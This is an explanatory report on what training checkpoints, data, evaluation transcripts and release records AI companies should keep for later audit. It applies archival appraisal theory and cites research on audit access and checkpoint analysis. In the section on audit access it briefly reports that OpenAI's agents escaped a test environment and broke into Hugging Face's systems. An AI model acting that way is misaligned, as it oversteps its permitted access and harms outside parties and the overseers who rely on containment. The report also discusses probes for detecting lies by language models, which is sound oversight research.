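# Which training checkpoints, data and evaluation logs AI companies should keep for later audit

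## What a training run leaves behind and what an audit asks of it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose performance is at or near the best of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the leaders in its proposal for outside checks on the companies that build such models. Companies train a model by running a program that feeds text to a very large mathematical function and adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the function predicts the text well. Further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves.

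When an AI company releases a model, it sells access to one set of weights. By then it has also stored the training text, many earlier copies of the weights (checkpoints), the code, the test results and the documents managers used to decide on the release. The company needs little of this to run the product, so it can delete most of it. But some of these files are the only evidence of how the company built the model and what it knew at the time, and if it deletes them, nobody can check its claims against them.

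### One model from collection to retirement

Closed companies describe their training only in outline. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026), published with its June models, lists internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data written by other models, which staff then deduplicated and filtered. Outsiders can see the details of training only in open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. These models are much smaller and less capable than frontier models, but as far as outsiders can tell, a frontier run goes through much the same stages on a larger scale.

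Developers first collect raw text from crawlers and other sources, then use programs to remove duplicates and low-quality pages. The Olmo team's cleaned pool held 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the team trained on up to 5.9 trillion. To make the training mix from the pool, one example recipe from the team drops the worst 40% of the text and repeats the best 5% seven times. So "the training data" can mean the raw text, the cleaned pool or the mix used for training, and each is a different set of files. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) allows four bytes per token, which puts Olmo's main pretraining mix at 23.7 terabytes.

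Part of the record lies outside the company. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the models and datasets used to make Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's chat model, and found 409 of them, in chains up to eight links long. This count is a minimum because the method finds only documented models and datasets.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model reads the mix in batches, and the program adjusts the weights after each one. The reading order is useful evidence because it shows what the model had and had not read by a given moment. Storing it can take almost no space. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026), a suite of small research models, computes the order from a seed, a single starting number, and its code can list the documents that any saved copy of the model had read. This works only while the code, the settings and the exact version of the text all survive.

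The base training of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, including crashes and restarts. It ended with shorter stages on selected data, and in one of them the team trained two copies in parallel and merged them. Side experiments leave files too. For mathematics alone, the team ran 80 short trials to evaluate 25 data sources. Each trial produces its own weights and scores, and most of these files record options the team did not adopt.

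Post-training comes next. The model first learns from worked examples and from pairs of better and worse answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Reinforcement learning leaves a new kind of record, the model's attempts. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, so even here, producing one finished model meant discarding a number of others.

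Before release, the company tests the model and people decide whether the results are good enough. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that companies log approvals and waivers alongside the technical data. According to the paper, such information is now often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

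Users then interact with the weights together with standing instructions to the model, filters, tools, and rules that route a request to one model or another. Staff can change any of these additions without changing the weights. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a company rarely runs a single model, and list research versions, partner previews and custom variants alongside the public product. Usage records start to accumulate at this point, often with a limit on how long they are kept. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that anyone who wants to use Fable has to accept 30-day data retention. Eventually the company retires the model and no longer has an operational reason to keep the files.

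### Checkpoints, transcripts and hashes

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Training programs write checkpoints at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A *weights-only checkpoint* holds the parameters at one moment, which is enough to run the model. A *full checkpoint* also holds the optimizer state and the position in the data, so training can resume from it.

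The optimizer is the part of the program that sets how far to move each weight. The usual kind, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the signals used to choose which way to move the weight) and one of their squares. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that resuming training from a checkpoint without these averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates. The averages also take up a lot of space. According to *TierCheck* (2026), a checkpoint needs 2 bytes per parameter for the weights in the 16-bit form used for computing, and 12 more for a precise 32-bit copy and the two averages. The full checkpoint is therefore seven times the size of the 16-bit weights.

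*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the contents of a real checkpoint from a model of 166.7 billion parameters. It comes to 1,863 gibibytes (about two terabytes), nearly all of it data for continuing the run, divided equally among the precise weights, the first average and the second average. The engineers leave out the 16-bit copy because the program can rebuild it on loading. The rest of the checkpoint, which documents the run, takes up less than a twentieth of a gibibyte. It includes the step count, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and the list of data files.

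A transcript is the record of one model run, including its prompts, written reasoning, actions and outputs. Reinforcement learning produces training transcripts, and testing produces evaluation transcripts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The score is separate from both. In one such test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The grading program marked this as a failure, so the score alone would not show that the model had found a better solution.

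A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Hashes help tell near-identical files apart. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the main download of one Olmo 2 model was identical to a checkpoint filed under a step number, and that another main download matched two differently named checkpoints. The code for *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) can regenerate the training texts, and the published hashes let a reader confirm that the new copy matches the original.

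A *hash commitment* is a hash of a file recorded on a known date, for instance by giving it to an outsider, so that an auditor can later check whether the file has changed. It cannot show that the file was accurate or complete to begin with. Nobody can recover the file from the hash, so the hash is of little use if the company deletes the file.

Whether the company could make a record again after deleting it varies a good deal from one kind to the next.

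| Record | Where it arises | Could the company make it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Collection | In part; web pages change and disappear |
| Filtered data and training mix | Collection | Yes, from the raw data with the same code and settings, except for text that another model wrote |
| Reading order | Pretraining | Yes, if code derives it from a seed and the data files are unchanged |
| Code and configuration | Every stage | No |
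| Checkpoints | Pretraining, post-training | Only by training again, from the start or from an earlier full checkpoint |
| Training transcripts | Reinforcement learning | Not reliably; outputs vary between runs |
| Evaluation transcripts | Testing | No; a repeat is a new trial |
| Decision papers | Testing, release | No |
| Usage records and live settings | Release | No |

### Four occasions for an audit

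In an audit, someone independent of the developers checks claims against evidence. The auditor may come from an outside firm, and Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for audits by third parties. But an auditor can also work inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that serves the company and answers to its board, so it is independent of the people who built the model, though not of the company.

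The most routine kind of audit is **checking a published safety claim**. If a company announces that its model failed to help testers with a cyberattack, the auditor wants the transcripts of those tests and the checkpoint that the testers used. The auditor also needs proof that the company released the same model to the public. One of the checks that Gomez and colleagues propose is a cryptographic comparison between the evaluated weights and the deployed ones. This kind of audit usually happens soon after release, while the staff involved are still around to explain their files.

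**Investigating an incident** is harder to prepare for because nobody knows in advance which day or conversation will matter. In an invented case from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint arrives months later. Investigators then need to know which version was live in that channel, with which instructions and settings, who approved it, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. A sample audit report by Gomez and colleagues, also invented, includes a finding that routine deletion had removed key data before the investigation began. Any fixed deletion period shorter than the time it takes to notice harm will cause the same problem.

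When a regulator or court is **enforcing a law**, it must determine whether the company did what the law required at the time. Because the company has something to lose, the regulator or court needs reason to believe that the records are original and complete, which a cooperative auditor might have taken on trust.

Last, researchers may be **asking a scientific question years later**. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* followed the emergence of bias in language models through the saved checkpoints of Olmo 2 and of Pythia, a suite published in 2023. This is an audit only in a loose sense, since it tests a claim about how models learn rather than about anyone's conduct. A study of how something develops needs a series of checkpoints from the whole of training, while an investigator may need one checkpoint and the logs of one afternoon.

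### What a higher level of assurance demands

Accountants have long distinguished "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, according to how sure auditors can be of their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier companies, each of which includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets to see | What can still escape |
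|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several checkpoints and variants; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs; parts of the training data; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
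| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

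The auditor takes less on the company's word at each higher level. At AAL-1 the auditor takes nearly everything on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to check whether staff ran them as described. This comparison is possible only if the company has kept the checkpoint and the original prompts, settings, scoring rules and transcripts. At AAL-3 the auditor directly verifies every material part of the safety argument. At AAL-4 the auditor aims to rule out deliberate deception, to a standard that could support a treaty between states.

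At the upper levels, the difficulty is establishing whether the company has shown everything that matters. If it refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw the unfavourable conclusion. When a file has been routinely deleted, the auditor knows just as little but has much less reason to blame the company.

Some of this evidence also has to be created at the right time. If engineers hash last year's ordinary log today, the hash can reveal only changes made after today. The choices engineers make during training therefore limit how much assurance any later audit can provide.

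In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. For now, then, auditors can realistically ask for what AAL-2 requires, which is samples of the logs and parts of the data. But an auditor has to be able to choose the samples, and can't do so from records the company hasn't kept.

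### The question

A company needs no retention policy for the weights of a model in service, because its business depends on them. The harder decision is whether to keep intermediate checkpoints, rejected data, raw transcripts and the remains of trial runs, which the company would otherwise delete once they stopped being useful to the work. For each kind of material it keeps, the company also has to decide in what form and for how long, so that an auditor could still use it on one of the four occasions. Archivists make the same decision about other people's papers and call it appraisal.

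A company can keep files from a training run without publishing them. Open projects do publish theirs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lets outsiders retrace every stage from released models, code and data, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints from each major stage, including reinforcement learning. But even an open project may keep more than it publishes. Oba and colleagues saved a full checkpoint every 20 billion tokens and released only some of them. Keeping a checkpoint doesn't require giving anyone access either. A company could hold one for ten years and show it to no one, or let a single auditor examine it in a locked room on the company's premises. Stored files can leak, but keeping them leaves open the options of publishing them or giving access later, and deletion permanently rules out both.

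The quickest answer is to keep everything because storage gets cheaper every year, and that premise needs testing.

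## How archivists decide what has lasting value

Archivists use *appraisal* to decide which records have enough lasting value to keep, and for how long. They were debating whether to keep everything long before digital storage existed. Two surges in government records forced them to address the question. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) recounts that the First World War left Britain with about as many new records as its Public Record Office already held. Between 1930 and 1952, the American federal government produced seven times as many records as in its whole previous history.

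The theories that followed are easier to compare using one hypothetical case, in which a company has decided that a new model is safe enough to release. The file on that decision contains a signed two-page approval, the minutes of the meeting, one engineer's written objection, a thirty-page test report, the 6,000 transcripts the report is based on, the weights-only checkpoint the testers used, and a few hundred chat messages, mostly about scheduling.

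### Selection by the creator

Sir Hilary Jenkinson, an English archivist at the Public Record Office, argued in his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) that archivists should not select records at all. He defined archives as papers that somebody drew up or used in the course of business and then kept for their own reference. Because these papers were not written for historians, he considered them impartial evidence, even when their writers were biased. Papers from one office also explain one another, so removing some weakens the rest as evidence. An archivist who picks out the important ones adds his own opinion to the evidence, and he will probably choose wrongly, because nobody knows what historians will want in a century. Jenkinson concluded that only the people who made the records can properly destroy them, and only if they consider the practical needs of their business and give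 no thought to posterity.

Jenkinson wanted offices to keep as few records as they could manage with, in good order. Under his "Golden Rule", if an accident wiped out the entire staff, a successor should be able to carry on from the files. People still misunderstood him. Tschan relates that an army officer in wartime Italy, after hearing Jenkinson's instructions, asked whether he now had to protect the invoices in the corner drugstore.

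At the company, a successor team would need the approval, the test report and the checkpoint, and probably the minutes. It wouldn't need the engineer's objection to run the model. It would have little use for the transcripts once the report was finished, and none for the chat. Staff following Jenkinson's rule could therefore discard, in good faith, the record an investigator would most want to see. His condition also can't be met here, because staff who expect an audit can't choose records as if no outsider will ever read them.

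Jenkinson won few people over on this point. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook (1999) notes that even colleagues very friendly to Jenkinson opposed his views on appraisal, and that the leading archivists of Canada and Australia set out the difficulties in a volume in his honour. One difficulty is that nearly every office eventually has no use for nearly all of its files, so if offices kept only what they needed for business, almost everything would be destroyed. Late in his career Jenkinson conceded that selecting records for research was inevitable, though he still did not think it was the archivist's job. German bombs destroyed 60% of the war records that had prompted him to start writing on the subject.

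### Evidence and information

Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives took nearly the opposite view. During the Second World War he had been records officer of the Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationing, so he had experience choosing which of a large agency's records to keep. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), he gives two reasons for keeping fewer records. Even the richest government can't pay for the space and staff to keep everything, and scholars couldn't find their way through so many records.

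Schellenberg distinguished a record's *primary* value, its use to the office that made it, from its *secondary* value to everyone else. Archives exist because records have secondary value, which he divided into two kinds. A record has *evidential* value if it shows how the office was organised, what it decided and how it carried out its decisions. It has *informational* value if a reader can learn from it about the people, things or events the office dealt with. An 1850 census return has mostly informational value, because a reader learns a good deal about one household and almost nothing about how the government worked. Some records have both values. Schellenberg's examples are records of diplomacy and war, where historians want to study the government's own conduct.

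Schellenberg's "evidential value" depends on the importance of what a record documents, not on how good the record is as proof. A memo that documents an important decision has high evidential value even if nobody can show that the surviving copy is genuine. Jenkinson was concerned with genuineness and relied on unbroken custody to establish it. For the release file, a hash commitment would help an auditor find out whether someone had altered the approval, but it would not help anyone decide whether the approval was worth keeping.

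To find the evidential records, an archivist asks which units made the decisions, which functions were central to the agency, and which papers show the direction of the work rather than its routine execution. Schellenberg wanted archivists to keep these records whether or not anyone could name a future use for them. Informational records had to pass three tests: uniqueness (whether the information exists elsewhere in as complete and usable a version), form (whether it is concentrated and people can read it without special equipment), and importance (whether it matters, and to whom). He put importance last because judging it is guesswork, while an archivist can settle the other two by checking facts.

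The approval, the minutes and the objection are evidential, so Schellenberg would keep them, along with the test report. The transcripts are harder to judge. They contain details of the model's behaviour that exist nowhere else, since a repeat of the test would be a new trial. W. J. Wilson, a historian at the price office, had proposed destroying administrative files once someone had written up the important contents. Schellenberg disagreed, arguing that official histories carry their writers' biases and that later readers need the originals to reach a different view. The test report is a poor substitute for the transcripts for the same reason, which supports keeping at least some of them.

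In 1956, the archivist T. R. Schellenberg gave less value to records that people needed expensive machines to read, such as punch cards and tape. He also advised against keeping records for specialists in highly technical fields, who he thought were unlikely to use archives. Taken literally, this advice would lead AI companies to discard their training checkpoints. But technical specialists are the most likely users of a checkpoint, so his assumption about who uses archives is a bad fit here. His advice to consult experts holds up better. When the National Archives had to appraise 65,000 cubic feet of old government accounts, it brought in specialists in military history, western history and public administration.

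Schellenberg also noticed that the more important a matter is, the less complete its documentation tends to be, because people settle important things in conversation. No selection rule can fix this. He quotes a description of the telephone as the "great robber of history". If the managers had agreed on the release by phone the night before, the minutes would record only their formal approval.

### Society's judgement

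German archivists never shared Jenkinson's objection to archivists taking part in appraisal, and *The Evolution of Basic Appraisal Principles* (Kolsrud, 1992) places England and Germany at opposite poles on the question. But the Germans had no agreed standard for appraisal. In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* (1972), Hans Booms, who worked at the German Federal Archives and later became its president, reviewed the proposed standards and rejected each of them. In his account, an older generation had relied on intuition, which in practice meant the values of its own society. Others had ranked files by how high the office that produced them stood in the hierarchy, so they did not have to look at the contents. East German archivists claimed that Marxism had solved the problem, but Booms showed that their working criteria were much the same as the West German ones.

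Booms argued that people give records their value, and that they do so by the standards of the society they live in. Archivists can't escape this, but they can at least use the standards of the people who were alive when the records were created, instead of today's. He therefore proposed a "documentation plan". A team of archivists would study the published opinion of a period of five to twenty years and list the events and controversies that had mattered at the time. A council drawn from fields such as administration, science, the media and business would discuss the list. The archivists would then look for the smallest set of records that covered it.

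Booms would choose what to keep from the release file based on what the public was arguing about that year. If newspapers were full of worries about cyberattacks, he would keep the transcripts of cyberattack tests, and the objection if it concerned cyberattacks, but could discard the other test records. This guards against a company deciding that its most embarrassing subject has no lasting value. But the public can't debate a danger it hasn't heard of, and the first sign of one may be in a discarded transcript on a topic nobody was discussing.

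In *Uberlieferungsbildung*, a 1991 lecture, Booms admitted that nobody in western Europe had ever used the plan. The East German archivists who had spent years attacking him had drawn up a similar one under a different name. They finished it in 1984, classified it, and never used it to appraise a file. They had based it on published opinion, but East German newspapers printed little beyond what the Politburo ordered. As a result, their plan directed archivists to collect proof of socialism's triumph from years in which the state was falling apart.

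Booms kept the principle but reduced the plan to a chronicle of what contemporaries had debated, which archivists would read before opening the files. He dropped the advisory council because, in his experience, historians always thought the most important records were the ones most useful for their own research. He trusted the officials who had made the records no more than the historians, since many were timid and wanted to destroy everything they had been involved in, while many others wanted to keep it all. His account counts heavily against Jenkinson because he had watched officials give advice on what to keep.

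### Functions before documents

Cook took from Booms the idea that society defines value, but rejected his method of judging that value from published opinion. Cook's alternative, *macroappraisal*, became the method of the National Archives of Canada. Before looking at documents, the archivist finds out what the institution is for, which of its functions matter most to the public, which units carry them out, how those units reach decisions, and how the people affected deal with them. The archivist then looks for documents, starting with the units that carry out the most important functions. *What is Past is Prologue* (Cook, 1997) describes the general shift as putting more emphasis on process than on product.

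Cook would first ask how the company decides on releases, including who can stop one, what testers do when they find a problem, and whether objections reach anyone with the power to act on them. He would keep the approval, the minutes and the objection because together they show how the process worked. He would also look outside the file for the rule that said who had to sign. He would keep the chat messages, which everyone else throws away, if the managers had really made the decision there. He would want transcripts mainly to show how testing informed the decision, so a modest selection would be enough.

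An archivist who knows how a process is supposed to run can tell when a record is missing, such as a reply to an engineer. Helen Samuels, who developed a similar method in the United States, wanted archivists to identify the records an institution failed to produce as well as those it did. This may be the most useful idea in the archival literature for an auditor.

Tschan doubts that macroappraisal solves the basic problem, because someone still has to judge importance, but of the office or function instead of the record. He cites the archival theorist Luciana Duranti, who objected that such methods assume a good source will have good contents. The criticism is fair, but a company could much more easily defend a ranking of ten functions to a sceptical outsider than a ranking of 6,000 transcripts.

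### What keeping costs

Other writers on appraisal also considered cost, but *Exploring the Black Box* (Boles and Young, 1985) made it a formal part of the decision. Frank Boles and Julia Marks Young, who had both worked on university records at the University of Michigan's Bentley Historical Library, objected to archivists stretching Schellenberg's categories to fit every kind of institution. Schellenberg had taken those categories from a 1943 law on federal records. They also argued that his premise that an accountable government should document itself was not self-evident, because it is a policy that somebody has to adopt. The governing body of a private organisation has to decide whether to document its own activities.

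Boles and Young's model has three parts: the value of the information, the costs of retention, and the political and procedural implications of the archivist's recommendation. The value depends on such things as how close the writer was to the events, whether the same facts appear elsewhere, and whether a record explains why something happened or only describes a routine. A memo on why a department denied someone tenure is more valuable than one on how to evacuate the building. Age alone does not make a record valuable. The costs are storage, processing, conservation and reference, which means helping people use the material. *Boles and Young appraisal plan*, a checklist made from their diagrams, divides processing into the expertise required, the supplies and the quantity of work. Storage is only one of the four costs, and much of the rest is staff time. The model has no formula for combining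 its three parts, so each archive sets the weights through its own policies.

Storing the approval, the minutes and the objection costs next to nothing, so the company would keep them for their value. The transcripts and the checkpoint also require labor, because someone has to remove personal details before outsiders can read the transcripts and maintain software that can still run the checkpoint. Under this model, the company might keep the report and a sample of the transcripts, and keep the checkpoint only if it was willing to pay for staff as well as storage. The "implications" would include pressure from a director who wanted the objection to disappear. Recording that pressure as a factor at least makes it visible to whoever reviews the decision.

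### Schedules, samples and second looks

Archivists try not to appraise documents one at a time. They rely mainly on the *retention schedule*, a table that states how long an office keeps each kind of record and what happens to it afterwards. Once the schedule is in force, as *The Paper Chase* puts it, records flow steadily into the incinerators or into the archives. Whoever writes the schedule makes all the important decisions, so archivists try to take part. In the American federal system, agency staff prepare the schedules under archivists' supervision. After a new archives law in 1988, the German Federal Archives developed schedules for the roughly 150 agencies below the ministries, looking for important records that the ministries did not already hold. A good schedule can make some appraisal unnecessary. For example, the German research ministry's annual reports list how much money each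 researcher received, so archivists don't need to go through the registry of grants.

Schedules suit routine records best. A claim closes on a known day, so the retention period can start then. A policy may stay in effect for decades, and Schellenberg points out that even after it is replaced, people need the old papers to understand the change. The release file poses the same difficulty. A rule to delete it ten years after the decision would be a poor one if customers were still using the model in year eleven.

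Archivists take samples of bulky case files, which consist of thousands of similar folders, one for each person or claim. Most such files are valuable only collectively, for what researchers can learn from them about a whole class of people. For the insurance and health-care files of German public employees, Booms suggested keeping those under names beginning with "La" for every fifth year. A clerk can apply this rule without reading the files, but the sample is not random, because surnames vary with region and descent, and it will miss most individual cases that later turn out to matter. Schellenberg quotes British guidance that recommends choosing specimens because they are typical, not for any incidental interest. Following that advice would be a mistake with the 6,000 transcripts. If the model did something dangerous in three of them, a 1% random sample would very probably contain none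 of the three. The company would have to use a separate rule to keep the alarming cases and sample only the rest.

Archivists typically reject most records. Booms reported in 1991 that the German Federal Archives rejected about 60% of the documents that ministries produced, and he thought it should reject another 25%, which would leave 15%. These figures are old and cover only the top level of one government. At the American price office, archivists reduced the records of the main programmes to less than 1% of the total. Note's *A Primer on Archival Appraisal Values* gives about 5% as a common estimate for institutions in general, but that is a rule of thumb, not a measurement.

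Some archivists would reassess the records they already hold and discard some of them. In *No Grandfather Clause*, Rapport (1981) proposed that archives review their holdings every twenty to thirty years and make a fresh case for keeping them, a practice called *reappraisal*. Leonard Rapport had spent some three decades at the US National Archives, which had accepted 400 feet of legal files from a defunct railroad agency on the understanding that somebody would soon check which were worth keeping. Rapport reviewed them more than forty years later and recommended destroying them all. In 1946 an appraiser had wanted almost 700 feet of records from the Wage Adjustment Board, a minor wartime body. Only 175 feet arrived, a colleague later cut these to 24, and Rapport thought less than half of that would be enough. He guessed that nobody had ever looked at 90% or more of the documents that public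 archives kept as proof of officials' good stewardship.

He explained that archivists keep useless records because nobody gets into trouble for keeping them, while colleagues never forget who threw away something that mattered. At the company, people would be more afraid of keeping a record than of discarding it, since the engineer's objection can embarrass them only if it survives.

Rapport's critics replied that he was treating an emergency measure as routine maintenance. *Invitation to a Bonfire* accepts broad reappraisal only where an institution's standards were themselves wrong, not to correct individual misjudgements. Powell, in *Archival Reappraisal*, says American archivists feared that Rapport's criteria would lead to the destruction of records simply because few researchers had used them. Rapport conceded that a record could pass any number of reviews and still be destroyed at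 the first one it failed. He suggested a review panel and a sort of public defender for records marked for destruction. The worry about use is serious for a safety file, which may sit unopened for years until something goes wrong. It would be reasonable to review the transcripts after ten years because they are bulky, but there is little to gain from reconsidering a two-page approval.

### Keeping everything

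Some respected people have always wanted to keep everything. In 1944 G. Philip Bauer of the National Archives argued that the government should save only records whose benefit to the public justified the expense. His colleague Herman Kahn answered that civilised people keep records for the same reason they rear their children, without asking whether it is worth the money. Rapport, who recounts the exchange, sided with Bauer. But he conceded that if space, materials, energy and staff were free and unlimited, he would save a copy of every document, however trivial, to provide for every future use, including those nobody has yet imagined.

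The digital version of the argument for keeping everything is that cheap disks now provide the space and full-text search replaces the staff. This is a strong reply to Schellenberg, who wrote that scholars could not find their way through such quantities of records when those records were paper on shelves. Today a reader can find the engineer's objection among a million messages in seconds, if she can guess a few of its words. Keeping everything also avoids the problem that troubled both Jenkinson and Booms, because nobody has to predict what later readers will want.

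Booms made an early argument against keeping everything. In 1972 he wrote that controlling the mass of records through modern data processing was "in itself no solution", because archivists would still need principles for judging what was valuable. On its own this is not very convincing, because someone who keeps everything can answer that readers will judge the records' value later, when they know more.

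Keeping every file does not by itself preserve context. Schellenberg says that much of a public record's meaning depends on its relation to the activity that produced it, and that if this relation becomes obscure, so does the record. A search of the company's files might turn up three drafts of an approval, and nothing would show which one the director signed unless somebody had noted it at the time. But deleting files does not preserve context either, and may damage it. Jenkinson opposed selection because the papers of an office explain one another. By 1991 Booms was also warning that archivists who pick out documents by subject, without regard to where they came from, end up with a useless collection. Companies can protect context by labeling and dating their records and linking each decision to the tests behind it. A company needs to do this whether it keeps the whole file or a tenth of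 it, and the more it keeps, the more it has to describe.

Rapport's list of things that would have to be free included staff, and three of the four costs in Boles and Young's model would remain if storage were free. Software can do some of the staff's work, though someone still has to check it. Whether managing a record costs more than storing it depends on the record. For the approval and the minutes, almost all the expense is the little time someone spends labelling them properly. A two-terabyte checkpoint needs hardly more labelling than a memo, and nobody reads it line by line, so storage may well be most of its cost.

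## What training checkpoints can show later

After a training run ends, the company no longer needs its checkpoints to recover from crashes, but an auditor can still use them. With one old checkpoint, she can run a test that nobody had thought of when the company released the model. With a series, she can estimate when the model acquired a skill or a fault. If the company also kept the right records, she can repeat part of the training from a saved checkpoint (*replay*) to check whether the company trained the model as it claims.

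### Running an old model on a new test

Researchers already run new tests on old checkpoints of open models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) did so with OLMo 2, the family before Olmo 3. Its test shows a model a few labels, some of them repeated, and checks whether the model answers with one of them. To make this possible, the Allen Institute only had to keep the weights and ensure that people could run them, without foreseeing the test.

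The same test couldn't show which skill came first in a Pythia model, because all six checkpoints tested did no better than guessing. A new test can be too hard for an old model.

For a commercial product, the auditor may also need the standing instructions, filters and tools that customers had at the time, since the model can behave differently without them. She also needs permission to query the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved.

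### Queries or internals

A company that lets an auditor in can allow her only to send queries and read the replies, or it can also show her the model's internals, the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to a reply. Companies resist showing the internals because doing so exposes more of their trade secrets. To measure how much access to the internals helps, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the model each probe had access to, how many queries it got and how large it was.

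In one task, estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people on average, more queries helped the probe at least as much as access to the classifier's internals. With reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between the groups depends only on the classifier's outputs, and an auditor who sees enough outputs can measure it.

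Access to the model's internals helped far more when the probe had to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it had, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose by 0.08 on average when the probe had the raw number behind the answer, by another 0.06 with the last internal layer, and by 0.05 with the layer closest to the input.

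The third task was spotting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Here, more queries could almost replace access to the models' internals. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. They did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. Even full access and the most data gave an average of only 0.67 on these, and more access sometimes lowered the score. This is a serious weakness for later audits, because an auditor who reopens an old model is often looking for a kind of fault that nobody has labelled examples of. The first two tasks also used toy classifiers with five inputs, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier model.

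Someone has to keep the weights whatever kind of access the company grants, because even an auditor who may only send queries needs a model that still runs. The company doesn't need to store the model's internal activations. Goyal and colleagues obtained them by feeding existing transcripts back through the models, so exact transcripts and a weights-only checkpoint are enough to recover very nearly the same activations the model had when it wrote a reply. If the company has deleted the weights, the auditor has only the text to work with. Probes given only the text scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model.

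### Dating a skill or a fault

A researcher can find when a model's behavior changed by running the same test on a series of checkpoints. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did this with six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. By the earliest one, 21 billion tokens into training, the model was already copying labels that appeared twice. It took longer to learn not to give a label when none recurred. It gave one anyway on 60 to 73% of such prompts at the first three checkpoints and on 3 to 17% at the last three, so the change came between 315 and 839 billion tokens. There were only thirty prompts of each type, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

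A series of checkpoints can sometimes also show a warning sign before a skill appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked at induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. A model with this skill that has read "A B" once predicts "B" when it reads "A" again. A simpler mechanism, which attends to the previous token, forms first. In the original OLMo model, this mechanism was in place at 8 billion training tokens and the skill at 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the mechanism was in place at 1 billion and the skill at 21 billion. An investigator might use the same method to check whether a company could have foreseen a dangerous skill, but the result so far is limited to one simple skill in small models.

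The smallest Pythia model learned induction and then partly lost it, with its score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Anyone who had only the final weights would conclude that the model had never been much good at it. Auditors also can't rely on binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of checkpoints, to find when a skill appeared, because it works only if the skill stays once it has appeared.

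Investigators can date a change in a model only to the interval between two surviving checkpoints, and that interval varies widely among open projects. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 model has a public checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, while Apertus, a Swiss open model, has one about every 210 billion. At four bytes per token, the training text between neighbouring checkpoints is about 16 gigabytes for Olmo and 840 gigabytes for Apertus. If a fault appears in that interval, an investigator who knows the order of the training data can list the text in both cases, but the Olmo text is much easier to search.

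Checkpoint spacing matters most at the start of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the circuits behind induction formed within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training in three small open models. The earliest public checkpoint of one of them, OLMoE, comes at 0.4% of training, when some of these circuits may already have formed. The first Apertus checkpoint comes at about 1.4%. For work on early learning, the Allen Institute released 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps, one every thousand steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used this series.

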